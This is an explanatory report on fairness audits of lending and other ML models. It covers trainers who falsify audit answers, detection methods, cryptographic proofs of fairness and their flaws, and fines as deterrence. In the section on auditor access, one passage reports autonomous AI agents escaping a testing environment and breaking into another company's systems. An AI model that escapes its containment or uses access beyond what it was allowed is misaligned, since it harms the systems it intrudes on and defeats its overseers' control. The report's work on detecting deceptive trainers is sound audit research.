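| 200 at random | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| 200 of the 450 that could widen the gap | 0.60 | 1.00 |

The bound covers only the middle column. Concentrating the audit on the 450 decisions limits how much further the model can favour A, but leaves the trainer free to favour B completely. In both audits the two figures add up to 1.6, as the formula from Godinot and colleagues requires when a fifth of each group is audited. An auditor who chooses cases to protect one group better therefore protects the other less.

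The trainer in the model of Verma and colleagues cares only about widening the gap, but few firms want to be as unfair as possible. A lender that approved everyone in A and nobody in B would lose money on A's defaulters and turn away B's good borrowers. A real trainer would be tempted to go back to the most profitable model. The lending data from Hardt and colleagues suggest that dropping demographic parity can be very profitable, but doing so leads to one particular model, whose gap is limited.

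A bound that covered only profitable models would be more useful to a regulator. Verma and colleagues take a small step towards one by experimenting with logistic regression and neural networks instead of assuming that the trainer can deploy any model. They looked for the most biased model that still matched the audit. The gap grew by less than the theoretical figure, and larger audits reduced the growth but did not eliminate it.

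The worst case still shows how much a regulator takes on trust when it knows the audit result but nothing about the trainer's motives. In the example, a pass with a gap of 0.1 doesn't by itself rule out a gap of 0.6 the following week.

### Checking answers against private knowledge

An auditor that knows something about the cases can check whether the model's answers are plausible. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2025) propose that the auditor collect cases with known outcomes, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid, and then run two tests. The gap between groups in the model's answers must be small enough, and the answers must not disagree with the known outcomes more often than a competent model's would.

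Suppose the auditor has 400 past loans, 200 from each group, and the best available models misjudge 15 per cent of them, or 60 loans. To avoid accusing honest trainers with slightly worse models, the auditor allows up to 20 per cent, or 80 mistakes. A trainer whose model makes 60 mistakes has room for 20 false answers that each add a mistake, enough to hide 10 percentage points of the gap between the groups. Lowering the limit to 16 per cent would reduce this to four false answers and 2 points, but any honest trainer whose model made more than 64 mistakes would fail.

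The auditor has to keep its outcomes secret. The paper proves that a trainer that knows the auditor's test can always find answers that look fair and honest, if such answers exist. A public dataset therefore offers no protection, even if the auditor chooses it carefully.

The method also works best where the groups' true outcomes differ most, because false answers that close the gap then contradict many of the outcomes and are easier to detect. If the groups repaid equally often, answers with no gap fit the outcomes well and false ones don't stand out. But an honest model will also contradict many outcomes if its trainer gave up accuracy to close the gap. The paper avoids this problem by assuming that an honest model always passes the plausibility test. A regulator that wants lenders to give up some accuracy for fairness can't assume this, and would have to set a limit that allows for models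 constrained to be fair.

In experiments on US census records and photographs of celebrities, the trainer could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. When the researchers increased the audit from 100 to 5,000 cases, the gap that the trainer could hide shrank towards zero for one easy task, recognising whether a person was smiling. In the other three settings, the trainer could always hide some gap. Good models for an easy task all have similar accuracy, so the auditor can set a tight limit. Loan repayment is hard to predict, so lending is probably one of the harder cases.

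### Comparing the audit with what applicants were told

Known outcomes show what a good model would probably decide, but the auditor wants to know what this model decided. Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues describe a two-source audit, which compares the answers that the trainer gives the auditor with decisions from a source the trainer doesn't control, such as the website that ordinary users see. Researchers made such comparisons informally before there was a theory of them. During the 2024 European elections, for instance, they found large discrepancies between TikTok's interface for researchers and its public one. A discrepancy is a reason to investigate but doesn't prove deceit, because it may be a technical fault.

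The sources seldom match exactly. For example, an audit interface for a recruitment tool might record each applicant's gender, while the public form has only a name. In the paper's main test, the auditor guesses gender from first names and is right 94.2 per cent of the time. An honest trainer would therefore produce about 7 mismatches in 127 comparisons, and the auditor should become suspicious only at around a dozen.

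The simulated model predicted high incomes from census records, and it gave women favourable answers at only 24 per cent of the rate for men. The trainer could pass an ordinary audit under the four-fifths rule by changing about 32 per cent of the women's unfavourable answers to favourable ones. The paper reports a 70 per cent chance of detection when 127 of 750 queries are cross-checks. Its own formula gives nearly 100 per cent for the same inputs, so an auditor would be wise to plan with the lower figure. Cross-checks also use up queries that the auditor needs to measure fairness. One way of dividing the queries made detection certain but left a margin of error of 57 per cent on the fairness estimate.

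The auditor must estimate the error rate of its guesses from independent sources, such as a census. A trainer that supplies this rate can overstate it, and the auditor will then mistake false answers for noise. The paper also recommends separate verdicts for unfairness and manipulation, because a trainer can be guilty of either without the other and the law may need to treat them differently.

Lenders have no public feed of decisions to compare, but a consumer group could collect the decision letters that applicants receive, with their permission. The volunteers need to include people from the groups whose decisions a trainer would want to disguise. They needn't be typical of all applicants, since the auditor only checks whether each file gets the same decision in the audit as in the letter.

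### Hiding the audit set

The 2026 paper by Godinot and colleagues takes a different approach and hides which cases count. Its oblivious audit works as follows:

1. The auditor and the trainer agree on a large candidate set of files, for example 2,000.
2. The trainer runs its model on all of them and stores the decisions in a table. It sends the auditor a commitment, a cryptographic seal that fixes the table without showing it, so that the trainer can't change the decisions later.
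3. The auditor picks 400 of the files at random and retrieves only those decisions. The trainer can't tell which ones it retrieved.
4. The auditor calculates the gap from the 400 decisions, as in an ordinary audit.

The third step uses private information retrieval, a technique for reading one entry in a table without revealing which one. Suppose the table holds the decisions 1, 0, 0, 1, where 1 means approval, and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the list 0, 0, 1, 0 and sends it to the trainer. The trainer multiplies each encrypted entry by the matching decision and adds up the results, which stay encrypted. Only the auditor can decrypt the total, which is 0, a refusal. The trainer does the same arithmetic on every row and learns nothing about the auditor's choice. The auditor learns no more about the model than it would in an ordinary audit of 400 cases.

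The cryptography is fast once the parties have set it up. Retrieving a decision took about a millisecond from a 128-kibibyte table, which can hold about a million yes-or-no decisions, and 3.6 seconds from an 8-gibibyte table. The trainer can leave its model unchanged but has to run it on the whole candidate set.

To catch false answers, the auditor includes a few checks, meaning cases for which it already knows the right answer, perhaps because it has seen the decision that the public service gave. If the trainer falsifies m of n answers and there are k checks, the chance of detection is

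1 − (1 − q × m/n)^k,

where q is the effectiveness of a check, the probability that the trainer fails to recognise it. In an oblivious audit, n is the size of the candidate set.

Take balanced groups, five checks and q = 0.8, and suppose the trainer wants to hide 0.01 of unfairness above the tolerance. In an ordinary audit of 400 cases it needs two false answers, and the chance of detection is about 2 per cent. In an oblivious audit with 2,000 candidates, the paper's theorem gives the number of false answers as

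(0.01 + √(2 ln(4/δ)/200)) × 1,000,

where 200 and 1,000 are the sizes of each group in the audit set and the candidate set, and δ is the risk of failing that the trainer will accept. For a 95 per cent chance of passing, δ is 0.05 and the square root is 0.209. The trainer then falsifies 220 answers, and the chance of detection rises to about 37 per cent.

Nearly all of that increase comes from the square root, which is a margin for sampling error. The larger set alone adds nothing. Hiding 0.01 among 2,000 cases takes 10 false answers instead of two, but the proportion is the same, so the auditor detects it just as rarely. However, the trainer no longer knows which 400 cases will count, so it has to make the gap on the whole candidate set much smaller than the tolerance to be confident of passing on a random part of it.

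The theorem also gives a number of false answers that is enough to pass 95 per cent of the time. This is more than a trainer needs for an ordinary sample, because the theorem's margin allows for the worst case. If the model approves about half of the applicants, the number needed is about 84 by a standard normal approximation.

| Audit | Trainer's chance of passing the fairness test | False answers | Chance that five checks detect them |
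|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 400 known cases | Certain | 2 of 400 | 2% |
| Oblivious | About 50% | 10 of 2,000 | 2% |
| Oblivious, normal approximation | 95% | 84 of 2,000 | 16% |
| Oblivious, paper's theorem | At least 95% | 220 of 2,000 | 37% |

The 37 per cent figure also requires a tolerance of at least 21 points, since the trainer can't reduce the gap below zero. Many regulators would want a stricter limit.

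Even so, the second row shows a real benefit of the oblivious audit. Two false answers guarantee a pass in the ordinary audit, but the same proportion of false answers in the oblivious audit leaves the trainer with an even chance of failing. An honest trainer whose true gap is exactly at the tolerance will also fail about half the time in either audit.

### Results on three datasets

Godinot and colleagues applied the method to credit-card defaults, criminal defendants and hateful posts on Twitter, with seven comparisons between groups. In each, the trainer wanted to hide half of its gap and have an 80 per cent chance of passing. These are five of the comparisons, with 50 checks:

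| Data and groups | True gap, in points | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Detection, ordinary | Detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card defaults, gender | 2.8 | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Card defaults, marital status | 0.9 | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| Defendants, race | 16.4 | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| Defendants, gender | 14.8 | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Hateful posts, language | 0.8 | 7 | 26 | 2% | 3% |

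The chance of detection often roughly doubles in the oblivious audit, largely because of the set-up. In all seven comparisons the sampling margin was larger than the tolerance, so the trainer couldn't meet the theorem's condition for passing. The paper assumes that the trainer would then remove the whole gap, whereas in the ordinary audit it removes only half, so the proportion of false answers is twice as high in the oblivious audit. The results are best read as worked examples of the theory, because the researchers measured the gaps and group sizes on real data but calculated the detection rates from the formula, and no trainer tried to deceive an auditor.

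The last row shows that the method does little to help a small group. The smaller language group made up about 8 per cent of the posts and the gap was tiny, so even 50 checks would almost never have caught the trainer. The paper recommends a large candidate set with plenty of people from each group, and an audit set balanced between the groups.

Hiding the audit set also doesn't stop a trainer from filling in the whole table with a different model from the one that applicants face. Only the checks connect the table to real decisions, so their quality matters more than the cryptography. The best checks use decisions that the lender has already sent to applicants. If outside experts label the cases instead, the model's mistakes will trigger the alarm even when the trainer is honest, and the detection formula doesn't account for these false alarms.

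### The access that auditors need

Trainers often resist giving auditors more access, citing trade secrets and personal data. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much different kinds of access help auditors. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors and varied the number of questions, the size of the auditor's network and how much of the audited model the auditor could see.

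To estimate a parity gap, the auditor mainly needed more questions. The researchers used 1,650 small models and between 4 and 100 questions per estimate. With a reasonably large network, extra questions reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while seeing inside the model reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap depends only on the model's decisions.

In the test of detecting false answers, a dishonest developer answered some questions with the model's response to another, similar case. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no decisions did no better than chance, however many questions it asked. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the auditor's performance rose by 0.08 when it could see the model's raw score. It rose by another 0.06 with the layer of the network nearest the output, and by 0.05 with the layer nearest the input. These gains are useful but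 leave the auditor far from certain. The models were also small and artificial, with only five inputs, and a trainer that falsifies its decisions might falsify the internal data as well.

Goyal and colleagues also describe how limited outside investigators' access can be after a serious incident. When autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, working at OpenAI's offices for six days. They could investigate seven questions agreed beforehand and could not query the main model involved. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report.

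For a credit-scoring model, the right access depends on what the auditor has to establish:

- **The size of the gap.** The auditor needs many decisions and reliable group labels. Measuring a gap to within about 10 points takes 400 cases in two equal groups, but measuring it to within 1 point takes about 40,000. A small minority needs a sample of its own.
- **Whether the answers are genuine.** It needs files and decision letters from real applicants, and repayment outcomes that the trainer hasn't seen. Raw scores and internal data can help, and the auditor can inspect them on the trainer's premises if secrecy is a concern.
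- **Whether the model has changed.** It needs the right to return without notice, repeat its old questions and add new ones. Repeating the old questions alone would miss a replacement that the trainer had designed to match them.

Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues point out that EU law focuses on special interfaces for auditors and does not address their access to the public-facing service. Providing for that access could be cheaper than opening up the model, and a trainer would find it harder to object on grounds of secrecy because its users already see the decisions.

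All of these methods assume that the auditor is honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a trainer who colludes with the auditor, and notes that even cryptographic proofs of fairness don't show that the auditor's data match the model's real answers. The risk is greater if the trainer chooses and pays the auditor. A regulator can reduce it by having a second auditor, whom the trainer did not choose, repeat part of the work with different cases.

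## Proving fairness or an explanation without revealing the model

Auditors have to rely on what trainers let them see, and trainers keep their models secret to protect them from rivals. With the right cryptography, a trainer can prove statements about its model without revealing it. The trainer needs one tool to commit to a specific model and another to prove that a statement about that model is true.

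### Sealing a model

A commitment is a short code that ties a trainer to a particular model without revealing it. To make one, the trainer writes the model's weights to a file, adds a long random number, and runs both through a hash function, which turns any file into a short code and cannot feasibly be run backwards. The trainer then publishes the code. If a court later orders the model revealed, the trainer hands over the file and the random number, and anyone can recompute the code and check that it matches the published one.

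The seal is binding, because the trainer can't find a second model that produces the same code. It is also hiding, because the code reveals nothing about the model. The random number matters most for short models. Without it, if a loan formula had three weights with 100 plausible values each, a rival could compute the codes for all million combinations and look for a match.

### Proving something about a sealed model

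A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer convince an auditor that a sealed model has some property without revealing the model. An honest trainer can always produce a convincing proof, while a trainer making a false claim has almost no chance of doing so. The auditor learns only that the claim is true.

The earlier loan formula can show how this works. Suppose the base of 400 points is public, but the weights of 4, 10 and −40 are secret. The applicant earns £30,000, has spent two years in her job and has missed one payment. The trainer says that its sealed weights add 100 points, which gives her a score of 500. It proves this as follows:

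1. The trainer picks three random masks, say 517, 82 and 903, and seals them. It also states the total they would give if they replaced the weights: 517 × 30 + 82 × 2 + 903 × 1 = 16,577.
2. The auditor picks a random number, say 7.
3. The trainer multiplies each weight by 7, adds the matching mask, and reveals the results: 545, 152 and 623.
4. The auditor applies these numbers to the applicant's file and gets 545 × 30 + 152 × 2 + 623 × 1 = 17,277. This should equal 16,577 + 7 × 100, and it does. The auditor also checks that the three numbers match the seals.

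The last check needs a kind of seal that allows arithmetic on the sealed numbers, which a hash code doesn't.

If the trainer had falsely claimed 160 points, enough for a loan, the auditor would have expected 17,697. To hide the lie, the trainer would have had to state 16,157 in the first step, which required knowing that the auditor would pick 7. Real systems choose from so many numbers that the trainer has almost no chance of guessing correctly. The weights stay secret because the auditor sees them only with the masks added.

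A neural network involves millions of multiplications and comparisons, and a proof about its output has to cover all of them. Most of the research is about avoiding some of this work.

### A certification in three steps

A full certification uses both tools, and each step removes a conflict that defeats an ordinary audit.

1. The trainer seals its model and publishes the commitment. It can't show the auditor one model and use another on applicants, because every later proof refers to the same seal.
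2. The trainer proves that the sealed model has the required property, such as a parity gap of at most 10 points on an audit set. The auditor no longer has to choose between trusting the trainer's answers and demanding its trade secrets. In the earlier audit of 400 applicants, ten false answers were enough to turn a fail into a pass. Here a false answer would make the proof fail.
3. With each decision, the trainer proves that the sealed model produced it from the applicant's file. The lender knows that it is getting the model it paid for, and the applicant knows that the certified model judged her.

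The third step can take the most time because the trainer has to repeat it for every application. *OATH* (Franzese, Shahin Shamsabadi and Haddadi, 2024) estimates that even a highly optimised system would need about nine minutes per query for one fairly large image-recognition network.

### Fairness for one applicant

Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *FairProof*, give each applicant a personal certificate. It states a radius ε such that, for every possible file x,

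if ‖x − x\*‖ ≤ ε, then f(x) = f(x\*),

where x\* is her own file and f is the model's decision. The distance ignores sensitive features such as gender. Anyone whose other features are within the radius therefore gets the same decision as she does, whatever their gender.

The system handles small neural networks of a common type that divides all possible files into regions and applies a linear rule in each. It searches outwards from the applicant's region until it reaches the nearest border where the decision changes. It repeats the search for every value of the sensitive features and reports the smallest distance in the certificate. To keep the proof short, the system measures the distance to the flat surface containing each border instead of to the border itself. This can make the reported distance too small but never too large.

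A large radius is only loosely connected with fairness. If a model ignores gender, the radius is the applicant's distance from the nearest point where the decision changes, so an applicant who barely qualifies gets a tiny radius even though the model is unbiased. A model that takes a few points off every woman's score can still give a large radius to an applicant who qualifies easily.

In the experiments, the networks that Yadav and colleagues labelled unfair got smaller radii. But the researchers made these networks by letting them overfit the training data, because earlier research had linked overfitting to unfairness. Overfitting can also bring the borders closer to everybody, so the test doesn't show that the certificate detects bias.

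### Fairness across many decisions

OATH, the system of Franzese and colleagues, certifies gaps between groups and avoids a slow proof at each decision.

First, the trainer seals its model and a calibration dataset, and proves that the gap on that dataset is within the limit. It meets the limit by giving each group its own cut-off, which many lenders are not free to do. When the model is in use, the applicant signs her file, the trainer signs its answer, and the applicant sends the auditor a hash of both. If the records later disagree, the signatures show who is lying. It could be the applicant, since someone who was refused might want to make the trainer look dishonest.

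Later, the trainer proves to the auditor that the gap across all the recorded decisions was within the limit, and that the sealed model produced a random sample of them. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of checks at 7,600 for a million decisions. If the trainer had used another model for one decision in 1,000, a sample of that size would miss every case only about 0.05 per cent of the time. At one decision in 10,000, it would miss every case 47 per cent of the time, but so few substitutions could change the gap between two groups of equal size by only 0.02 percentage points. The number of checks hardly depends on the number of decisions, so a lender that makes more decisions needs fewer checks per decision.

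Franzese and colleagues assume that trainer, auditor and applicants don't collude, that every applicant is a real person, and that the files are truthful.

### Fairness from the weights alone

Zhang and colleagues avoid running the model on any cases at all. For logistic regression, their system calculates a fairness score

¼ × |Σ wᵢδᵢ| + ½ × Σ |wᵢ|Δᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight on feature i and δᵢ is the difference between the two groups' averages on it. Δᵢ is the furthest that anyone's value lies from the average of their own group. The trainer proves the score using only its sealed weights and these group statistics, which might come from a census. The score is an upper limit on the gap, so lower is better.

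The limit is usually too high to rule anything out. For example, suppose a model has weights of 1 and 0.5, the group averages differ by 0.4 and 0.2, and nobody is more than 3 from their group's average. The first term is 0.125 and the second is 2.25, so the proof shows only that the gap is at most 238 percentage points, when no gap can exceed 100. Every model in the paper's fairness tests had a score above 1, and one neural network with a gap of 8.7 points had a score of 2,022.

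To make the score usable, Zhang and colleagues suggest either adjusting it for a model's size and number of layers, so that different designs would share one scale, or comparing it with reference scores from public models of the same design. They report that the score is a good indicator of fairness among models that share a design. On census income data, three logistic regressions with gaps of 19.2, 7.4 and 4.8 points scored 10.3, 8.9 and 1.2, which at least ranks them correctly. Three neural networks with gaps of 13.8, 9.5 and 0.7 points scored 98, 57 and 55. The second and third networks look almost equally fair by this score, although the second's gap is nearly 14 times as large as the third's.

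The formula also limits the difference in average predicted probability, not the difference in approval rates. If a model gives everyone in group A a 51 per cent chance of repaying and everyone in group B a 49 per cent chance, the averages differ by 2 percentage points, but a lender with a 50 per cent cut-off would approve all of A and none of B.

### Proof of correct training

A lender may also want to know where a model came from. *ZKBoost* (Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues, 2026) lets a trainer prove that its hidden model came from running XGBoost on a sealed dataset. XGBoost is a popular method for tabular data that builds a series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones. The proof rules out a model that the trainer wrote by hand or trained on records outside the dataset.

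Repeating the whole training inside a proof would be very slow, so ZKBoost checks the finished trees instead. It finds where each record ends up in a tree, works back towards the root, and confirms that every split was the best one available. No tree's proof depends on another's, so the trainer can prove them in parallel. ZKBoost also replaces floating-point numbers, which different machines can round differently, with fixed-point numbers. This changed accuracy by at most 1 per cent.

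The software that produces such proofs can have weaknesses. Its arithmetic wraps round at a large number, as a clock does at twelve, and Melissaris and colleagues note that a dishonest trainer could exploit this to pass off a model that the training never produced. They add checks that keep the numbers in range, and warn that other systems for proving statements about models have the same problem.

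Correct training doesn't make a model fair. A proof of correct training is just as valid when the sealed records are biased or the trainer picked them to suit itself.

### Proving an explanation

A lender that explains refusals with LIME could run it on a different model from the one that made the decision, or adjust the settings until the explanation suits the lender. In *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025), the lender seals the model in advance and fixes the settings, either publicly or under a seal. With each decision, the applicant gets a proof that her explanation came from that model and those settings.

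They had to change three parts of LIME to make this practical:

- **Altered copies.** A lender could pick variations of the applicant's file that suit it. In ExpProof, the lender seals a random number in advance, the applicant sends another, and the system generates the variations from the sum. Neither side can control the result.
- **Weights.** LIME weights each copy with an exponential function that proof software can't compute directly. ExpProof looks up the values in a table, or simply gives every copy the same weight.
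- **The fitted formula.** The lender doesn't prove each step of the fitting. It supplies the finished formula and a second calculation that shows how low the fitting error could possibly go. If the formula's error is close to that minimum, no other formula could fit much better.

Yadav and colleagues measured fidelity by taking 1,000 points near an applicant's file and counting how often the explanation's formula and the model gave the same decision. They averaged this over 50 people from each of three datasets, two of them on credit. The simplified versions did about as well as standard LIME, with differences smaller than the spread in the results. The researchers favour drawing the copies from a bell curve and weighting them equally, which was faithful and took fairly little computation to prove.

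A correctly computed explanation can still be uninformative. Suppose the cut-off is 560 and the applicant scores 300. The model refuses every slightly altered copy of her file, so the best-fitting formula is a constant, and no feature matters in the explanation. The proof is still valid, and the fidelity measure would even be perfect, because the formula and the model give the same refusal for every nearby file.

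A variant called BorderLIME deals with this by moving away from the applicant's file in several random directions until the decision changes, then explaining the model at the closest altered file it finds. Its explanations were at least as faithful as those of standard LIME. But for an applicant 260 points short, that file describes someone whose finances are very different from hers.

The proof also can't detect a model deliberately trained to produce harmless-looking explanations. Fixed settings stop the lender from choosing a new method for each case, but the lender still chose the original method from several that might have given different reasons.

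### What the proofs cost

| System | What it proves | Models | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof | A radius around one applicant within which sensitive features make no difference | Networks with two hidden layers of 2 to 8 units | On German credit records, 1.17 minutes and 43.5 kilobytes per decision |
| OATH | The gap between groups on calibration data and on real decisions | Any model that produces a score, up to 42.5 million parameters | 0.23 seconds per decision while the applicant waits; 0.005 to 9.7 seconds per decision for the later audit |
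| FairZK | A fairness score based on weights and group statistics | Logistic regression, and networks of up to 47 million parameters | 3 to 6 milliseconds and about 1.6 megabytes for logistic regression; 343 seconds for the largest network |
| ZKBoost | That a model came from correct training on sealed data | XGBoost and random forests | On random forests, 3 to 6 times faster than Sparrow, an earlier system |
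| ExpProof | That a LIME explanation is correct | Networks with two hidden layers of 16 units; forests of 5 or 6 trees | 1.17 minutes and 10.4 kilobytes per explanation; 4.85 minutes and 18.3 kilobytes with BorderLIME |

The trainer does nearly all the computation, and an applicant can check an ExpProof proof in about a tenth of a second. She could wait five minutes for an explanation of a mortgage refusal, but a shop couldn't wait that long for a credit decision at the till. FairProof and ExpProof are also limited to models that are tiny by commercial standards.

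Published timings of OATH differ widely. Franzese and colleagues report less than ten seconds per query for a network with 42.5 million parameters. Zhang and colleagues estimate that OATH would need 343,000 seconds, about four days, to prove the fairness of a network with only 62,000 parameters. A lender should ask for a timing on its own model before relying on either figure.

### A valid proof about an unfair model

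*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) showed that a trainer can pass a cryptographic audit with a model that fails badly in use. One model was more than 99 per cent accurate on the audit set but less than 30 per cent on new cases from the same population. In the fairness tests, models had almost no parity gap on the audit set but a gap of nearly 100 points on new cases.

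The cryptography worked as intended in these tests and proved true statements, but only about a particular audit set. The trainer had seen at least part of that set before it sealed its model, so it could prepare a model for those cases.

Luck and colleagues examined nine published schemes and found six at least partly exposed. Three had no protection, and the other three were vulnerable if the auditor used public data, as their papers had suggested it could. FairProof and OATH were among the three that were not exposed, FairProof because it certifies each decision on the applicant's own file and OATH because it later checks real decisions. OATH's first step would be exposed on its own if the trainer supplied the calibration data.

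A proof of correct training doesn't solve the problem, because a trainer can follow the training method exactly on data prepared for the audit. Standard statistical tests comparing the training data with the audit set didn't reliably detect this preparation.

The most extreme results came from decision trees, which can memorise individual cases. The difference was smaller for a neural network trained on employment records, which was 89 per cent accurate on the audit set and 70 per cent on other cases, but it would still matter to a lender or a regulator.

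### A stricter definition of security

The repair starts with a better definition of what an audit should guarantee. Let t be the highest parity gap that the regulator wants to allow, and let δ be a margin for sampling error. The model passes if its measured gap is at most t + 2δ. Luck and colleagues require four things of the audit:

- A model whose true gap is at most t passes, except with a small probability.
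- The trainer can't change its model after sealing it.
- The auditor learns nothing about the model except that it has the required property.
- A model whose true gap is more than t + 4δ fails with high probability, whatever the trainer does.

The true gap is the gap across the whole population from which the cases are drawn. Earlier definitions covered only the gap on the audit set, so they lacked the last requirement. A model with a true gap between t and t + 4δ may pass or fail, because no finite sample can separate every good model from every bad one.

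### Sealing the model before choosing the cases

The protocol that meets this definition has three steps, and their order is essential:

1. The trainer seals its model and sends the commitment to the auditor.
2. The auditor draws new cases at random from the population, independently of the model and its training data, and sends them to the trainer.
3. The trainer proves in zero knowledge that the sealed model's gap on these cases is at most t + 2δ.

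Oblivious audits, by contrast, seal a table of answers after the trainer has seen the candidate files.

The guarantee follows from a standard result about random samples, Hoeffding's inequality. If a model is fixed and the auditor draws n people from a group, the chance that the approval rate in the sample is wrong by δ or more is at most 2e^(−2nδ²). Suppose the true gap is more than t + 4δ. To pass, the measured gap would have to be at least 2δ too small, so the approval rate in at least one group would have to be wrong by δ or more. Adding the chances for the two groups gives

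probability that the model passes ≤ 4e^(−2nδ²),

where n is now the number of people in the smaller group of the audit set. The inequality holds only if the model was fixed before the auditor drew the sample. If the trainer saw the cases first, it may have fitted the model to them, and the sample is no longer random as far as that model is concerned.

The guarantee requires a lot of data. The table assumes that t is 10 points and that the chance of wrongly passing a model is at most 0.1 per cent.

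| People in the smaller group | Margin δ, in points | Highest measured gap that passes | Guaranteed limit on the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 14.4 | 39 | 68 |
| 1,700 | 5 | 20 | 30 |
| 10,400 | 2 | 14 | 18 |
| 41,500 | 1 | 12 | 14 |

An audit with 200 people in each group, as in the earlier example, would guarantee almost nothing. The formula covers the worst case, so a more exact calculation would give a somewhat smaller required sample size.

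Whether the last row is practical depends on the trainer's model. Zhang and colleagues needed 5.4 seconds to prove the decisions of a logistic regression on 45,222 census records, so 83,000 cases might take about ten seconds. Proving a large neural network's decisions on the same 83,000 cases, at 9.7 seconds each, would take more than nine days.

### Keeping the test data fresh

The trainer sees the cases during the proof, so the auditor can't safely use them again. Luck and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. The auditor can collect new data for every audit, which is expensive. It can use more cryptography to hide the cases from the trainer during the proof, which adds computation. Or it can keep auditing real decisions, as in OATH, but then it detects an unfair model only after the model has been used on some applicants.

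The auditor should also limit how many times a trainer may submit a model. If each unfair model has a 0.1 per cent chance of passing, a trainer that submits 100 of them has about a 10 per cent chance of getting at least one through, even with a new sample each time. Every update to the model needs a new seal and a new sample.

In the third step, the auditor could use the existing proofs of accuracy as they are. Proofs about training are harder to repair, because the trainer has to supply the training data. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person in a dataset could sign their own record, so that a trainer couldn't duplicate it. In lending, banks could sign the records they supply. Nobody has yet shown that such a scheme would be efficient and would stop every kind of prepared data.

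### What no proof settles

Someone still has to choose the fairness measure and the limit, and the same model can pass or fail under a correct proof depending on that choice. The perfect model in the earlier lending example has a parity gap of 30 points, so it would fail a certificate that limits the gap to 10 but pass one based on equal opportunity.

A proof also can't show that the inputs are true. If a bank leaves out its worst loans or an applicant exaggerates her income, the sealed model will process the false figures correctly and the proof will still be valid. A bank's signature shows where a record came from but not whether it is accurate. Franzese and colleagues leave false applications to other safeguards, such as legal penalties for lying to a lender.

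The stricter guarantee also does not cover applicants who change their behaviour, because it applies only to new cases from the population that the auditor sampled. In the earlier example of a fairness reversal, the constrained model's gap grew from 14 to 38 points once applicants responded. A trainer could have sealed that model, passed an audit on fresh cases from past years, and proved that every later decision came from the sealed model. Only an audit of the new applications would have revealed the larger gap.

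Finally, a certificate for the trainer's model doesn't cover what the lender does with the score. The lender may apply its own cut-off or let an employee overrule the result. To prove that its final decisions are fair, the lender would have to seal its own rule as well and account for every exception.

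## Setting penalties, the order of moves and auditors' pay

A trainer that earns more by keeping its model unfair has little reason to prove anything about the model or to answer an auditor honestly. Regulators can change these incentives through the size of the fine, the order in which the parties act and how auditors are paid.

### When a fine outweighs the gain

Take a lender that trains its own scoring model and would make £10 million a year from it with no fairness constraint. In the credit data that Hardt and colleagues used, equal opportunity kept 92.8 per cent of the maximum profit, so complying would cost this lender £720,000 a year. Let G be that gain from staying unfair, p the yearly chance that a regulator catches the lender, and F the fine. Unfairness is a losing bet on average when

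p × F > G.

Regulators can also fine honest lenders by mistake. If this happens with probability q, an honest lender expects to pay q × F in fines, and the condition becomes (p − q) × F > G. The table uses detection rates of 2 and 16 per cent, roughly how often five checks caught a small lie in the ordinary and oblivious audits described earlier.

| | Detection rate 2% | Detection rate 16% |
|---|---|---|
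| Fine needed if the regulator never errs | £36 million | £4.5 million |
| Fine needed if 1% of honest lenders are fined | £72 million | £4.8 million |
| Honest lender's expected wrongful fines per year, at that higher fine | £720,000 | £48,000 |

A lender of this size may not have £36 million. Raising a fine beyond the amount that would bankrupt the firm adds no deterrence, so if the detection rate is low, there may be no fine that works. The last row shows a second problem: at the lower detection rate, an honest lender expects to lose as much to mistaken fines as fairness costs it, and might reasonably leave the market. Better detection helps with both problems.

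The fine also has to cover the whole period of the violation. If the first audit comes after three years, the lender will have gained £2.16 million, and a fine based on one year's gain would be only a third of what it should be.

### A trainer and two regulators

Yaghini and colleagues simulate how a trainer responds to penalties in a repeated game called SpecGame. The trainer wants an accurate model. One regulator sets a limit γ on unfairness, measured in most of the experiments by the parity gap. The other limits ε, the privacy budget in differential privacy. Roughly, one person's record can change the probability of any training result by a factor of at most e^ε, so a smaller ε means better privacy protection.

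Each regulator's loss is the amount by which the model exceeds its limit, or zero if the model complies. The trainer's loss is

error + λ₁C₁ × (excess gap) + λ₂C₂ × (excess ε).

The regulators choose C₁ and C₂, the fines per unit of violation. λ₁ and λ₂ convert these fines into equivalent amounts of error for the trainer, and only the trainer knows their values. For the face-recognition data in the experiments, the researchers estimated λ₁ at 0.3 and λ₂ at 0.01. With C₁ = 3, each point of excess gap is therefore as bad for the trainer as 0.9 points of extra error. With C₁ = 1, the equivalent is only 0.3 points, so a trainer that can reduce error by more than that for each extra point of unfairness will pay the fine.

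In the game, the regulators measure every model and fine every violation. A regulator that caught only 16 per cent of violations would have to raise C₁ from 3 to nearly 19 to have the same effect.

### Searching along the trade-off curve

The researchers use an algorithm called ParetoPlay to find where the game settles. It works on the trade-off curve, the set of models for which improving accuracy, fairness or privacy makes at least one of the others worse.

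1. Before the game, the algorithm trains many models with different limits on the gap and on ε, works out the curve and shares it with all three parties.
2. If the regulators lead, they choose their limits from the curve.
3. The parties take turns. Each shifts the settings a little in the direction that reduces its own loss. A regulator can shift only its own setting, while the trainer can shift both.
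4. After each move, the algorithm trains a real model at the new settings and redraws the curve, so that errors in estimating between known points do not build up.
5. The steps get smaller each round until the settings stop changing.

The result is a correlated equilibrium, in which a shared signal suggests a move to each party and none gains by ignoring it, as with drivers at a traffic light. The researchers preferred this to the usual kind of equilibrium because the usual kind is harder to compute and can leave both the trainer and a regulator worse off than necessary.

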